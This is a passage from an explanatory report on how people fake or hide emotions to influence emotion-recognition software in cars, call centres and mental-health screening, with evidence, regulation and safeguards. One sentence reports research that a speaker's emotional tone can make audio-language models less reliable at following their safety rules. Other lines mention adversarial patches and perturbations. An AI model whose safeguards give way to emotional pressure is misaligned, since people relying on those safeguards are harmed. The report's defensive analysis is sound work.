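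Under these rules, when the camera can no longer track the driver, the car should tell the driver why, treat their attention as unknown, and give collision warnings earlier. If the view does not return, the car should ask the driver to take the wheel, and if the driver does not respond, it should slow down. Someone who can't be tracked for an innocent reason, such as a hat or an unusual face, can still drive manually and loses only the automation.

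However, interventions that start at the same time can work against one another. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on the images a driver assistance system uses to perceive the road, along with interventions by the human driver and by automatic safety mechanisms. Timely interventions helped prevent accidents, but the researchers concluded that designers need to resolve conflicts among them. The attacks concerned the road ahead, so the results apply to driver monitoring only by analogy.

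A similar conflict could arise if a car wrongly infers that its driver is distracted. Under Euro NCAP's rules, a car may respond to distraction by strengthening its lane support, for example by requiring more steering force to override it. Suppose the car has labelled an attentive driver as distracted, and the driver swerves across a lane marking to avoid a fallen ladder. The driver now has to steer against more resistance than usual, so support meant to compensate for slow reactions slows the swerve.

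Designers can reduce the danger by deciding in advance which commands take priority. A firm, deliberate movement of the wheel or brake should override any action based on the driver's estimated state. Only one system should command the steering at a time. Laboratories should test the interventions together, with the monitoring deliberately set to report the wrong driver state. This test would cost little and would cover accidental errors as well as attacks.

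### Why emotion should not control the car

Driver monitoring already acts on the vehicle in some cases. Euro NCAP awards points to a car that brings itself to a safe stop or slows to less than 10 km/h when its driver is unresponsive. This is justified by observable behavior, since a driver whose eyes have been closed for six seconds cannot be driving safely, whatever the reason. The risk of an error is also easy to measure, because a laboratory can ask a tester to close their eyes and time the response. Anger is harder to test because the laboratory cannot confirm that a tester who was asked to be angry actually is.

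False alarms would also be frequent if anger were rare. Suppose a driver is angry in one of every 100 minutes, and a detector flags 90% of angry minutes and 5% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85% of its flags would be wrong, and a car that slowed down at every flag would slow needlessly about three times an hour. This assumed accuracy is generous, given how far attacks and ordinary conditions reduce the performance of models such as those in SRED.

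Even correctly inferring that a driver is angry would not settle how the car should respond. Some angry drivers follow the car ahead too closely, while others drive normally and complain about the traffic. Slowing the car could make the tailgaters angrier and put the others at risk from the vehicle behind. Someone outside the car could also provoke anger by sounding a horn or shining a light, and no check on the sensor would reveal this.

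A car could still use an estimate of the driver's emotion to suggest a break or turn down the music, since a mistake would do almost no harm. For anything that affects steering, braking or speed, it should respond to what the driver is doing, such as following too closely, drifting out of the lane or looking away from the road. Feigning calm would then not help a driver who is following too closely, because the car would respond to the gap ahead and not to the driver's face.

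## Customer service: evidence from call centres and voice agents, and workable safeguards

Unlike carmakers, call centres often use software that scores emotion directly. The customer and the employee who answers may each want to influence the score. What either could gain depends on how the firm uses it.

### What firms do with the score

Much of the emotion-aware software in customer service is used to assess employees. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a case study of workplace monitoring, describes systems that purportedly rate an agent's friendliness and empathy from tone of voice, and others that give agents instructions on how to speak during a call. One product, Cogito, shows agents visual cues while they talk. MetLife, Humana and Zurich adopted it, according to The Outline's *This software encourages call center workers to do more emotional labor*. Burger King has piloted a chatbot in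 employees' headsets that evaluates their friendliness, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI now tracks worker emotions, not just productivity*, which cites The Atlantic.

A score can also trigger help for the employee. TechSpot reports that First Horizon Bank used a stress score to decide when to show its agents a montage of family members set to calming music. The inputs included customers' survey answers, their time in the queue and how often they had called back, none of which an agent can change by sounding tense.

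Other systems score the customer. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese power company's call centre where an assistant transcribed calls and showed the agent a tag for the customer's emotion. In the best-documented case, a Hungarian bank ranked customers by anger after their calls had ended. This differs considerably from the earlier example, in which a caller's score sends the call straight to a senior agent, but the caller would have much the same motive to influence the score.

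### A ranked list at Budapest Bank

Each night, Budapest Bank's software searched new recordings of customer calls for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional state. It then sorted the customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees marked the ones to call back. The Hungarian data protection authority describes this process in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board. The bank also used the results to rate its call staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

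Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the authority examined the period from May 2018 to September 2021. In February 2022 the authority found serious breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The bank had not told customers about the analysis or given them a way to object. It had identified a high risk to their rights in its own impact assessment, but had not put the documented safeguards into practice. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully, and fined it 250 million forints, about 650,000 euros. A 2025 report by CMS still listed this as Hungary's largest GDPR fine.

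The findings concern privacy, so they do not show how often the list was right. But the design has a weakness that a simple threshold lacks. Suppose employees have time for 30 callbacks a day, and ten callers feign anger well enough to reach the top 30, displacing ten other customers. The bank would not notice, because the list would be as long as before and the displaced customers would not know they had lost a place.

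Two features limited the incentive to cheat. The reward was a callback, which is worth little to someone who wants money today. Customers also had no reason to fake emotions because they did not know the software existed, but the authority found this secrecy unlawful.

### Stress scores in benefit claims

From 2007, British councils tried using voice risk analysis to detect fraud in housing benefit claims, with support from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked in four areas. The call began with harmless questions, such as the claimant's name and address, and the software used the answers to set a baseline for the voice. The employee then read out a script about income, savings and household members. If the software detected a suspicious change from the baseline, the employee heard a beep.

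Employees considered the beeps alongside behaviour such as nervous laughter or stalling. They fast-tracked low-risk claims. High-risk claimants faced a second call, a request for documents or a home visit.

The DWP's evaluation graded the results by type of claim. The figures below are quoted from the evaluation in *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a Ministry of Truth blog post highly critical of the technology. The last column is the remainder.

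| Type of claim | Councils | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | No positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an existing claim | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Change of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claim | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The trials cost £2.16 million, according to a report in *The Register* reproduced in *Lie detectors abandoned*. The Department for Work and Pensions said in its answer to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) that it could not conclude that the process worked "effectively and consistently" and had decided not to use it.

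The blogger obtained the trial data and calculated that about half of the high-risk claimants whom officials checked had a wrong claim, compared with just over a fifth of the low-risk claimants. The process therefore did better than chance overall, but its performance varied enormously, from 10–15% of high-risk claims being wrong in the worst trial to more than 90% in the best.

The blog describes the software's own predictive value as zero and cites independent tests in which it performed no better than chance. The council data cannot confirm or refute this, because they combine the effects of the software, the script and the employee's judgement. Adams and colleagues report that staff considered the telephone conversation itself most useful, followed by the script, the claimant's behaviour and, last, the beeps. Background noise could set off the beeps, and some beeps seemed random.

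Deterrence may also explain the good results, because people who believe that a lie detector works may correct or withdraw a false claim even if it doesn't work. But most of the claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed did not know that software had analysed their voice, so deterrence is a less likely explanation. However, the interviews covered only people rated low risk, and claimants who withdrew out of fear may have been more aware of the software.

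Deterrence is also easy to overstate. Harrow council's reported savings fell from £420,000 in May 2008 to £110,000 in March 2009. The first figure counted as would-be cheats 132 people who had refused to complete the assessment.

Dishonest claimants had little need for a countermeasure, because the process missed more than 80% of the overpayments that officials eventually confirmed in both Harrow and Lambeth. It rated only 16 of 90 overpaid claimants as high risk in the Harrow trial data, and only 29 of 192 in the first phase in Lambeth. If officials checked only a sample of low-risk claims, the true share missed was even higher.

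A more accurate product with the same design would have a further weakness, because it would compare each answer with the speaker's own baseline. A claimant could reduce the difference that triggers the beep by sounding calm when asked about savings or agitated when asked for a name. Checking for an unusual baseline would catch some of these claimants, but it would also flag honest people who find any call from the council frightening.

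### Employees who perform for the score

Employees have more opportunity than callers to learn how to get a favourable result from the software, because callers usually get no feedback until the call is over. An employee who sees a cue every few sentences can change their voice, watch the result and try again, which is the access a black-box attacker needs.

Some systems even show employees what to change. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, drew on 200 Reddit posts and interviews with ten workers. One worker had taught English online under software that analysed her face, voice and movements. The software reported that she had smiled in only 17 of 30 minutes, moved her hands too much and looked away from the camera. Poor reports could reduce her pay, and repeated ones put her job at risk. She said that she smiled a lot and looked away to pick up teaching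 props. Even if the report was inaccurate, a teacher who received it would know which behaviours to fake for a better one.

A customer support worker in the same study said software had wrongly flagged her as angry three times on one call. Each flag sent the call to a supervisor and led to closer monitoring, so she had a reason to sound gentler than the conversation required.

Evidence that people game other workplace measures is stronger. Workers in the study used mouse-moving devices to fool activity trackers. The study also cites older research on call-centre staff who left lines open after hanging up or pretended to be on the phone. Scientific American reports that South Korean job coaches often make clients practise job interviews with AI.

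The evidence on emotion scores is mainly what workers say they do or would do. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* and found that the technology may enforce an employer's expectations about which emotions to display, and that workers may fake the expected emotion to keep their real feelings private. Participants in a study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues expected either to conform in this way or to refuse, for example by quitting. Interviews can establish that workers have a motive to fake emotions, but they cannot measure whether doing so changes anyone's score.

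It would also be hard to say when such acting counts as deception, because sounding cheerful with a rude customer is part of the job, and vendors sell live cues as a way to make agents do it. The employer is misled only if it treats the score as evidence of something else, such as good service. An agent who learned to produce the right tone would raise the average score even without solving more problems.

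Most of the 13 employees Qin and colleagues interviewed at the Chinese power company ignored the software's emotion tags, because they could hear for themselves how the customer felt. One said that the software only judged volume and mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. If she was right, a caller could trigger the tag by speaking louder, and someone who speaks loudly because they are hard of hearing might trigger it on every call. But this is one employee's impression, and Qin and colleagues had no usage logs to confirm how often staff overrode the tags.

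### Why feigned anger is hard to document

Neither the EDPB's summary of the Budapest case nor Qin and colleagues' interviews include a report of a customer feigning an emotion to change a score. This absence is weak evidence that customers don't do it, because a convincing act sounds like a real complaint, and the firm has little reason to investigate a caller it has just placated.

A recording also cannot show whether a caller exaggerated their anger to influence the software or the human agent. Customers exaggerated their anger long before software analysed their calls, because it can work on people. If a caller shouts at an agent and the score rises as a side effect, the caller has influenced the software without attacking it.

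Counting angry calls would not resolve this. Suppose a firm announces that it measures tone, and the share of calls labelled "angry" then rises from 10% to 11%. In 10,000 calls, that is 100 more angry calls, over three times the standard deviation expected from chance. The firm could be fairly sure something had changed, but a billing error or a longer queue would have the same effect.

An experiment could separate these causes. The firm could switch off every consequence of the score for a random half of its customers and tell them so. Billing errors and long queues would affect both halves equally. If the customers whose scores still had consequences sounded angrier, the difference would estimate how much of their anger was put on to influence the score, but it would not identify which individuals were acting.

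### Automated voice agents

Many automated agents convert the caller's speech into text, pass it to a language model and read out the reply. Transcription keeps angry words but loses the caller's tone unless the operator adds an emotion label to the transcript. Other agents use an audio-language model, which processes the sound directly. It need not produce a separate emotion score, so there may be no threshold to adjust or label to inspect, and the caller's tone could affect any part of the reply.

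*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a speaker's emotion can affect how reliably these models follow their safety rules. Refunds are different because a service agent works within a policy and often has to look up an order before paying. The earlier results on angry buyers may not apply to refunds either, because those language models were free to bargain.

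An operator can test its own agent by synthesising the same complaint in calm, angry and frightened voices, with identical words and account details, and comparing the credits, policy breaches and transfers to a person. The test should include complaints from customers who are entitled to a refund, customers who are not, and borderline cases. A bias towards angry callers will probably be easiest to detect in the borderline cases, where the policy leaves the agent some discretion.

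The test has to be fairly large. If calm callers receive a credit in 30% of borderline cases and angry callers in 36%, the operator needs about 960 calls in each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using synthetic callers instead of human ones keeps the cost low. The operator should repeat the test after each update because a new version of the model could respond differently.

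### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The guidelines also interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress at work.

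A ban on using voices to measure stress leaves other methods open. According to NYU's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, researchers who followed 18 agents in a South Korean city's call centre for a month found that call length, type of inquiry and agents' typed notes were among the strongest predictors of stress after a call. None of these is obviously biometric data, so software that used only them might fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The ban may also not cover a firm that scores only its customers' voices and then ranks its agents by how angry their customers sounded, because the firm infers nothing about the agents' own emotions, even though the software's errors would still harm them.

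Software that scores customers is lawful but counts as high-risk under Annex III of the Act. Its provider will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and make the system resistant to attack. Article 15 mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Read literally, the second phrase could include a caller's feigned anger, though legislators probably meant computed perturbations. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027.

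The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. A firm that uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, and providers must design voice agents so that callers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. A European call centre therefore cannot rely on callers' ignorance, as Budapest Bank in effect did, and should assume that anyone who listens to the opening announcement knows that tone matters. The United States has no federal equivalent of the workplace ban, according to Tech Brew.

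### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

The most useful safeguard is to base credits on facts in the customer's account, such as a late delivery or the number of hours without electricity. An "angry" label then cannot trigger a credit, whether the caller faked the anger or added an adversarial perturbation to the audio. This costs little where the records already exist. Some complaints, such as rudeness by an employee, leave no record, so a person should be able to award a small sum after hearing what happened.

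Firms can limit the remaining damage by restricting what a score can trigger. A reasonable rule is that a score may prompt an offer of help but never a refusal of help, a payment approval or a weaker security check. Under this rule, a fraudster who sounds calm still has to prove their identity, and a frightened customer is not treated as a suspect. If an "angry" label can only add someone to a callback list, each false label takes a few minutes of an employee's time. The firm should also reserve some callbacks for customers chosen without the score, so that people who feign anger cannot fill the whole list.

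Human reviewers should listen to a random sample of calls to find out whether the score is related to anything useful, such as an unresolved problem, but the firm should not expect them to detect callers who are good at faking emotion. In the British trials in Coventry and Doncaster, officers made home visits without knowing what had happened on the first call, so that expectations would not influence their findings. They also visited 5% of the fast-tracked claimants. A call centre could similarly hide the score from its reviewers and give them both flagged and unflagged calls. With 200 of each, it could estimate the share of real problems in each group to within about seven percentage points.

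Looking for repeated patterns takes little effort, but the results are easy to misuse. Suppose 10% of calls receive an "angry" label and a firm has a million customers who each call five times. If the labels were independent, about ten customers would be labelled angry on every call by chance. The real number would be far higher, because someone whose heating has been broken for a month will be angry each time. Repeated anger should therefore prompt the firm to check whether it has fixed the fault. The same recording or synthetic voice on several unrelated accounts is much better evidence of an organised attack.

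Detecting synthetic voices can help against operations that place thousands of calls, but not against customers who fake emotion in their own voices. Some legitimate callers use synthetic speech because they cannot speak, and others may have an AI assistant call for them. A firm that detects a synthetic voice should therefore ask for stronger proof of identity and then handle the complaint normally. Hanging up would punish these callers, and an attacker could try again with better software.

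Employees have much less reason to act cheerful for an emotion-scoring system if their employer doesn't use the scores in staff appraisals. European law already prohibits that use where the score concerns the employee's own emotions. Employers can instead appraise staff on resolved complaints and repeat calls. An agent can still close a complaint without solving it, but repeat calls help reveal this in a way that the agent's tone can't.

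### The cost to distressed customers

Every measure that reduces the advantage of sounding angry also affects customers whose anger or distress is real. If a firm stops giving priority to people who sound upset, someone in trouble may wait longer. This harm is smaller than it seems, because a score based on tone already misses people who go quiet under stress or speak in a flat voice. A better approach is to ask callers directly whether they are in danger, without an essential service or in need of extra help, and to give priority to those who say yes. Some callers will lie, but for an electricity company, moving a few undeserving callers to the front is a less serious problem than missing a customer whose medical equipment has lost power.

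The British councils typically exempted elderly people and claimants with a learning disability or mental health problem from voice risk analysis. This meant the software could not flag them as suspicious, but it also denied them the fast track. In Aberdeen, staff said the quickest claim in the trial took 23 minutes from call to decision, whereas the old process could take six to eight weeks. Since employees attributed most of the benefit to talking to claimants, the councils could have offered these people the same call without the voice analysis.

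## Health: evidence from screening tools and support apps, and workable safeguards

Customers mostly gain by sounding more upset than they are. In health care, hiding distress is more dangerous than exaggerating it, because a patient who seems well to the software may get no help.

### What is in use and what is research

Health software infers distress in three main ways. A screening tool analyses a short recording or text for signs of depression. A monitoring system follows signals from a wearable device, such as heart rate and sleep, over weeks or months. A support app, usually a chatbot, looks for signs of a crisis in what its user types or says, and may respond with a helpline number.

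Companies already sell voice analysis, but as an aid and not as a diagnosis. Canary Speech (2026) announced a free 45-second voice check for consumers and also offers software that analyses conversations between patients and clinicians. The company says that voice analysis does not replace a clinical diagnosis, and its announcement gives no accuracy figures. Other voice screens are still research. At the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, a model that combined voice with clinical data was right for 60–78% of 423 volunteers, most of them aged 18 to 25, according to Rai (2026), in *Can a simple voice note help detect depression before symptoms worsen?*

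Predicting depression from wearables is also at the research stage. Leiden University and the fitness-tracker maker Garmin began a five-year study in 2023, according to *Akár egy telefonos applikáció is előre jelezheti az öngyilkossági kísérletek kockázatát* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. The article also describes a tool from the company Deliberate AI that interviews people briefly each day and analyses their voices and faces. The tool is in a pilot programme of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

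Support apps are the most widely used and the least regulated. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app maker's website, reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices as of 29 September 2026, but that none used generative AI (models that compose new text or speech) for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared some prescription software to treat patients already diagnosed with a psychiatric condition, such as Motivista, cleared in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia.

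### The largest test of a voice screen

According to its maker, the product Kintsugi Voice has the largest recent validation of a voice-based depression screen. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each participant spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456.

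The table gives the tool's sensitivity (the share of depressed people it flagged) and specificity (the share of non-depressed people it did not flag).

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

The tool missed about four in ten depressed men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it learned less about men because they made up only 27% of the training data, or that it associated a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression.

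The headline figures leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the tool gave no result and recommended further evaluation. If these people were depressed at the same rate as the rest, the tool flagged only about 57% of all depressed participants (71.3% of the 79% who received a result). The *Annals Journal Club*, a discussion guide from the journal that published the study, asks readers how the researchers handled this group and why testing on part of the original sample differs from testing on a different population.

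Depression was also unusually common in the sample. Just over 45% of participants scored above the depression threshold, whereas about 8.6% of Americans have a major depressive episode. In the study, 69% of the tool's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 20% would be correct in a population where 8.6% of people have depression.

The study's main weakness as evidence about deception is its reliance on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. A participant who hid their depression on the PHQ-9 counted as healthy, so if the tool detected depression in that person's voice, the study recorded an error. Participants also had little reason to hide anything, because they gave no names and the result had no effect on their care or work. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

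ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a stricter test that Kintsugi planned, which would compare its tool with a structured interview by a clinician in up to 1,000 adults. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for an FDA committee in November 2025, the company's founder, Grace Chang, defended leaving 35% of people without a verdict, arguing that American primary care screens fewer than 4% of visits for depression. She also described the analysis as "invisible to the patient". Patients who don't know about a screen have no reason to deceive it, but they also cannot refuse it. The Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank over similar secrecy.

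The product is no longer on sale. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was ending commercial operations and releasing its core work to the public. It had been seeking De Novo classification, the FDA's route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. According to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed the application. If so, the FDA never ruled on whether the tool worked.

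AlphaNeural's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* reproduces the company's description of the released model, a successor trained and evaluated on about 35,000 people. The release lets independent researchers test the model more easily than they could test a private product, but it also lets attackers study it.

According to its description, the model uses only the sound of the voice, not the words. That is hard to take for granted because the model is built on Whisper, a transcription network. Whisper's internal features must carry a good deal of information about words, and further training on depression scores could have kept any of it that helped predict those scores.

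### When positive words hide depression

In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this kind of reliance on words using DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. A language model labelled 9,234 of the participants' utterances by sentiment. Depressed people's utterances were 36.2% negative and 30.0% positive, compared with 30.2% negative and 35.2% positive for the other participants.

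If negative words occur more often in training recordings labelled "depressed", a model can learn to treat negative words as a sign of depression and positive words as a sign of health. It then tends to miss people with what Li and colleagues call camouflaged depression, who keep their language positive or neutral, consciously or not, while their voices still carry signs of the illness.

The shortcut in DAIC-WOZ is real but small. In 20 utterances, a depressed person would produce about seven negative ones and a healthy person about six, and chance alone would make either count vary by about two. Li and colleagues call the link strong and cite a significance test, but a test on more than 9,000 utterances can detect even a weak association. Sentiment alone would therefore be a poor way to identify who is depressed, although a model could combine it with other clues in the words.

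To weaken the shortcut, Li and colleagues generated speech that contradicts it. They first trained a network to represent how depressed a voice sounds as 32 numbers, while penalising it for retaining information about the speaker or the words. They then trained a speech synthesiser to use those numbers to produce positive or neutral sentences in a depressed-sounding version of a participant's voice. They added this synthetic speech to the training data of three depression detectors. A detector that relied on sentiment would make mistakes during training and have to use the voice instead.

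The table shows results for 47 people whose speech was not used to train the detectors. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for depressed and healthy people, so a detector cannot score well by classifying only the larger group correctly.

| Detector | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Relative gain | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 | 0.526 | 9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
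| NUSD | 0.514 | 0.577 | 12% | 30.0% | 47.1% |
| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 | 0.551 | 5% | 38.6% | 40.0% |

The reported gains of 9%, 12% and 5% are relative; in absolute terms, macro-F1 rose by 0.044, 0.063 and 0.026. If the test group had the same share of depressed people as the whole collection, about 14 people in it were depressed, and the largest rise in sensitivity means that two or three more of them were detected. Random guessing would score a macro-F1 of about 0.48 on such a group, so DepAudioNet was no better than chance before the change, and the other two models were only slightly better. After the change, all three still missed more than half of the depressed people.

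When Li and colleagues used an ordinary voice-cloning system to generate similar sentences for comparison, macro-F1 fell for all three detectors. This supports the method because it suggests that the benefit comes from the depressed-sounding voices, not just from having more recordings.

But the 47 people were an ordinary test group, and Li and colleagues did not identify any who were masking depression. The detectors improved slightly overall, but the gains don't show whether they became better at finding people who hide depression. A direct test would need people with clinician-diagnosed depression who habitually hide their symptoms.

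### How often people conceal or exaggerate

DepFlow does not report how often people conceal depression, and clinical research offers only rough figures. *Suffering in Silence* (Bell, Franks and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,054 adults in California on telling a primary care doctor about depression. Of these, 43% gave at least one reason for not doing so, most often a worry that the doctor would recommend antidepressants. The survey measured reasons for staying silent rather than actual concealment, so the share of depressed patients who conceal symptoms at a given visit could be much lower.

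Exaggeration depends on what the person stands to gain. Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues (2002) asked American neuropsychologists, who assess memory and other mental abilities, about 33,531 cases for *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration*. They judged that 30% of disability cases and 29% of personal injury cases probably involved exaggeration or faking, compared with 8% of medical cases without such a claim. These are professional estimates, and nobody could check them against what the patients really felt.

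Clinicians use validity tests to help detect exaggeration. Some include questions about symptoms that are rare even among severely ill people, and others use tasks so easy that most ill people can do them. Suppose 70% of exaggerators and 10% of honest patients fail a test. Among 1,000 disability claimants, 300 of whom exaggerate, 210 exaggerators and 70 honest people would fail, so 75% of those who fail would be exaggerating. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, 80 of whom exaggerate, 56 exaggerators and 92 honest people would fail, so most of those who fail would be honest.

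A failed test also does not show why the person failed. Exhaustion, confusion or a poor grasp of the language can produce the same result as deceit, and a person who exaggerates may still be seriously ill. Most of these tests are designed to detect exaggeration, so they offer little help with patients who understate their symptoms.

### Deception in a screen of 1,000 people

Concealment and exaggeration affect a screening tool differently. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, with a tool that has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%, close to Kintsugi's figures. Without deception, the tool flags 70 of the depressed people, misses 30, and wrongly flags 225 of the other 900.

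If a fifth of the 70 people the tool would have caught successfully mask their depression, it misses another 14, or 44 in all. Separately, if 5% of the 900 people without depression (45 people) feign it and 90% of them succeed, the tool flags about 40 of them. It would have wrongly flagged 11 of the 45 anyway, so feigning adds only about 29 flags.

| | No deception | Masking only | Feigning only | Both |
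|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 70 | 56 | 70 | 56 |
| Depressed people missed | 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| Other people flagged | 225 | 225 | 254 | 254 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 24% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Share of unflagged people who are depressed | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

Feigning barely changes the quality of the flags, because most of them are already ordinary errors. It adds 29 assessments, during which the clinic can discover the mistake. Masking raises the number of missed patients by nearly half, and the clinic has no reason to reassess any of them. A clinic that monitored only the share of correct flags would see a fall from 24% to 20%, which it could easily attribute to chance.

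The strongest argument for voice screening, as the example also shows, is that it can reach more patients. The PHQ-9 is more accurate, with a sensitivity and specificity of 88% according to Mazur and colleagues, so it would find 88 of the 100 depressed people if everyone completed it honestly. But if the clinic gave it to only 4% of patients, in line with the screening rate in American primary care, it would find three or four. A voice screen given to every patient would still flag 56, even after losing 14 to masking. This only helps if the clinic has enough staff to assess the nearly 300 people it flags, and if nobody treats the other 700 as healthy.

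### Distress detection in support apps

Clinicians usually oversee screening tools, but a support app may be the only thing that responds when someone is in danger. There is little evidence on how well these apps detect distress. A systematic review cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* found only two trials that explicitly monitored harmful events, though some newer studies do so. Many trials rely on users' reports of satisfaction or improvement, which reveal little about crises the app missed.

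Clarigent Health made an app that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to assess students' suicide risk. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* reports that more than 80 schools in Cincinnati had used the app and that the company appeared to have shut down in early 2025. Later that year, the founders of Yara AI, a therapy chatbot, closed it after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025). Neither closure shows how often these products missed crises.

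FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a proposal from two Massachusetts Institute of Technology speakers that developers give independent researchers access to their systems. The researchers could then simulate crises with invented patients. This would avoid exposing real people to risk, and an operator could repeat the tests after every update. The tests would need many simulated crises, because an app that responded correctly to 300 out of 300 could still have a true failure rate as high as 1% on such cases. Real users may also express distress in ways that the simulations omit.

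Some apps pass worrying conversations to a licensed counsellor. At the same meeting, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting such a requirement with too few staff. If an app with 100,000 daily users flagged 1% of them each day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A company that could not afford this might raise the threshold for a flag, and the app would then miss more people even without an attack.

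### Cybersecurity rules and their limits

American law treats the security of a medical device as part of its safety. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of connected devices to include security evidence in their applications to the FDA. They must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, show that their design processes keep it secure, and list its software components. The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to specify minimum security measures, including protection against unauthorised access.

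These rules suit attacks by outsiders, such as intercepting data from a wearable or changing a stored score. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model among the threats to consider. However, it was still a draft in September 2026, according to Moen, and did not bind manufacturers.

A patient who hides distress does not breach any security control, so regulators would have to address concealment through the clinical evidence they require. For example, they could ask how well a screening tool performs when patients have something to lose from a positive result. A manufacturer could study this by telling a randomly chosen half of its volunteers that their doctor would see the result and the other half that it would stay anonymous. It could then interview everyone confidentially to see whether the tool missed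 more depressed people in the first group.

The security law also covers only products that need FDA's permission. Moen explains that FDA's wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, lets low-risk products make claims about managing stress, but not about helping to treat an anxiety disorder. Two apps with the same model and weaknesses can therefore face different rules if they are advertised differently. At the November 2025 meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, who spoke about the wellness app Ash, argued that existing guidance already covers the main risks and that stricter rules could hold back low-risk products that help people.

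FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Members wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing it and to agree a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also wanted trials to analyse false negatives, the cases a device misses. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. The summary lists invented answers, bias and changes in data over time as weaknesses of language models, but does not discuss deliberate deception. Moen found no public follow-up from FDA by late September 2026. The agency had listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as planned, without a date.

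### Safeguards for patients who hide distress and patients who exaggerate it

Clinical assessment after a flag is essential, since about three in four flags in the example are wrong even when nobody cheats. Clinicians can also catch most feigning by asking follow-up questions and looking at the person's history. At 20 minutes each, 295 assessments would take about 98 hours, and the extra flags from feigning would add another ten hours. A clinic could reduce this work by giving flagged people the PHQ-9 first. If its errors were unrelated to those of the voice screen, about 89 people would still need assessment, about 70% of them depressed. But this step would miss another eight depressed people, plus any who hid their symptoms on the questionnaire. Anyone who asks for help should therefore see a clinician, whatever the two results are.

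Follow-up assessment helps only the people a tool flags, so a negative result should never reassure anyone. In the example, a negative result lowers the chance that a person is depressed from 10% to about 4%, or 6% with masking. The safest design never shows patients a "healthy" result. If the software has to display something, it should state that the test often misses depression and explain how to get help. Clinicians should not use a negative result to cancel an appointment or discount what a patient or relative tells them. These safeguards cost almost nothing, although companies that market their tools as a source of reassurance may resist them.

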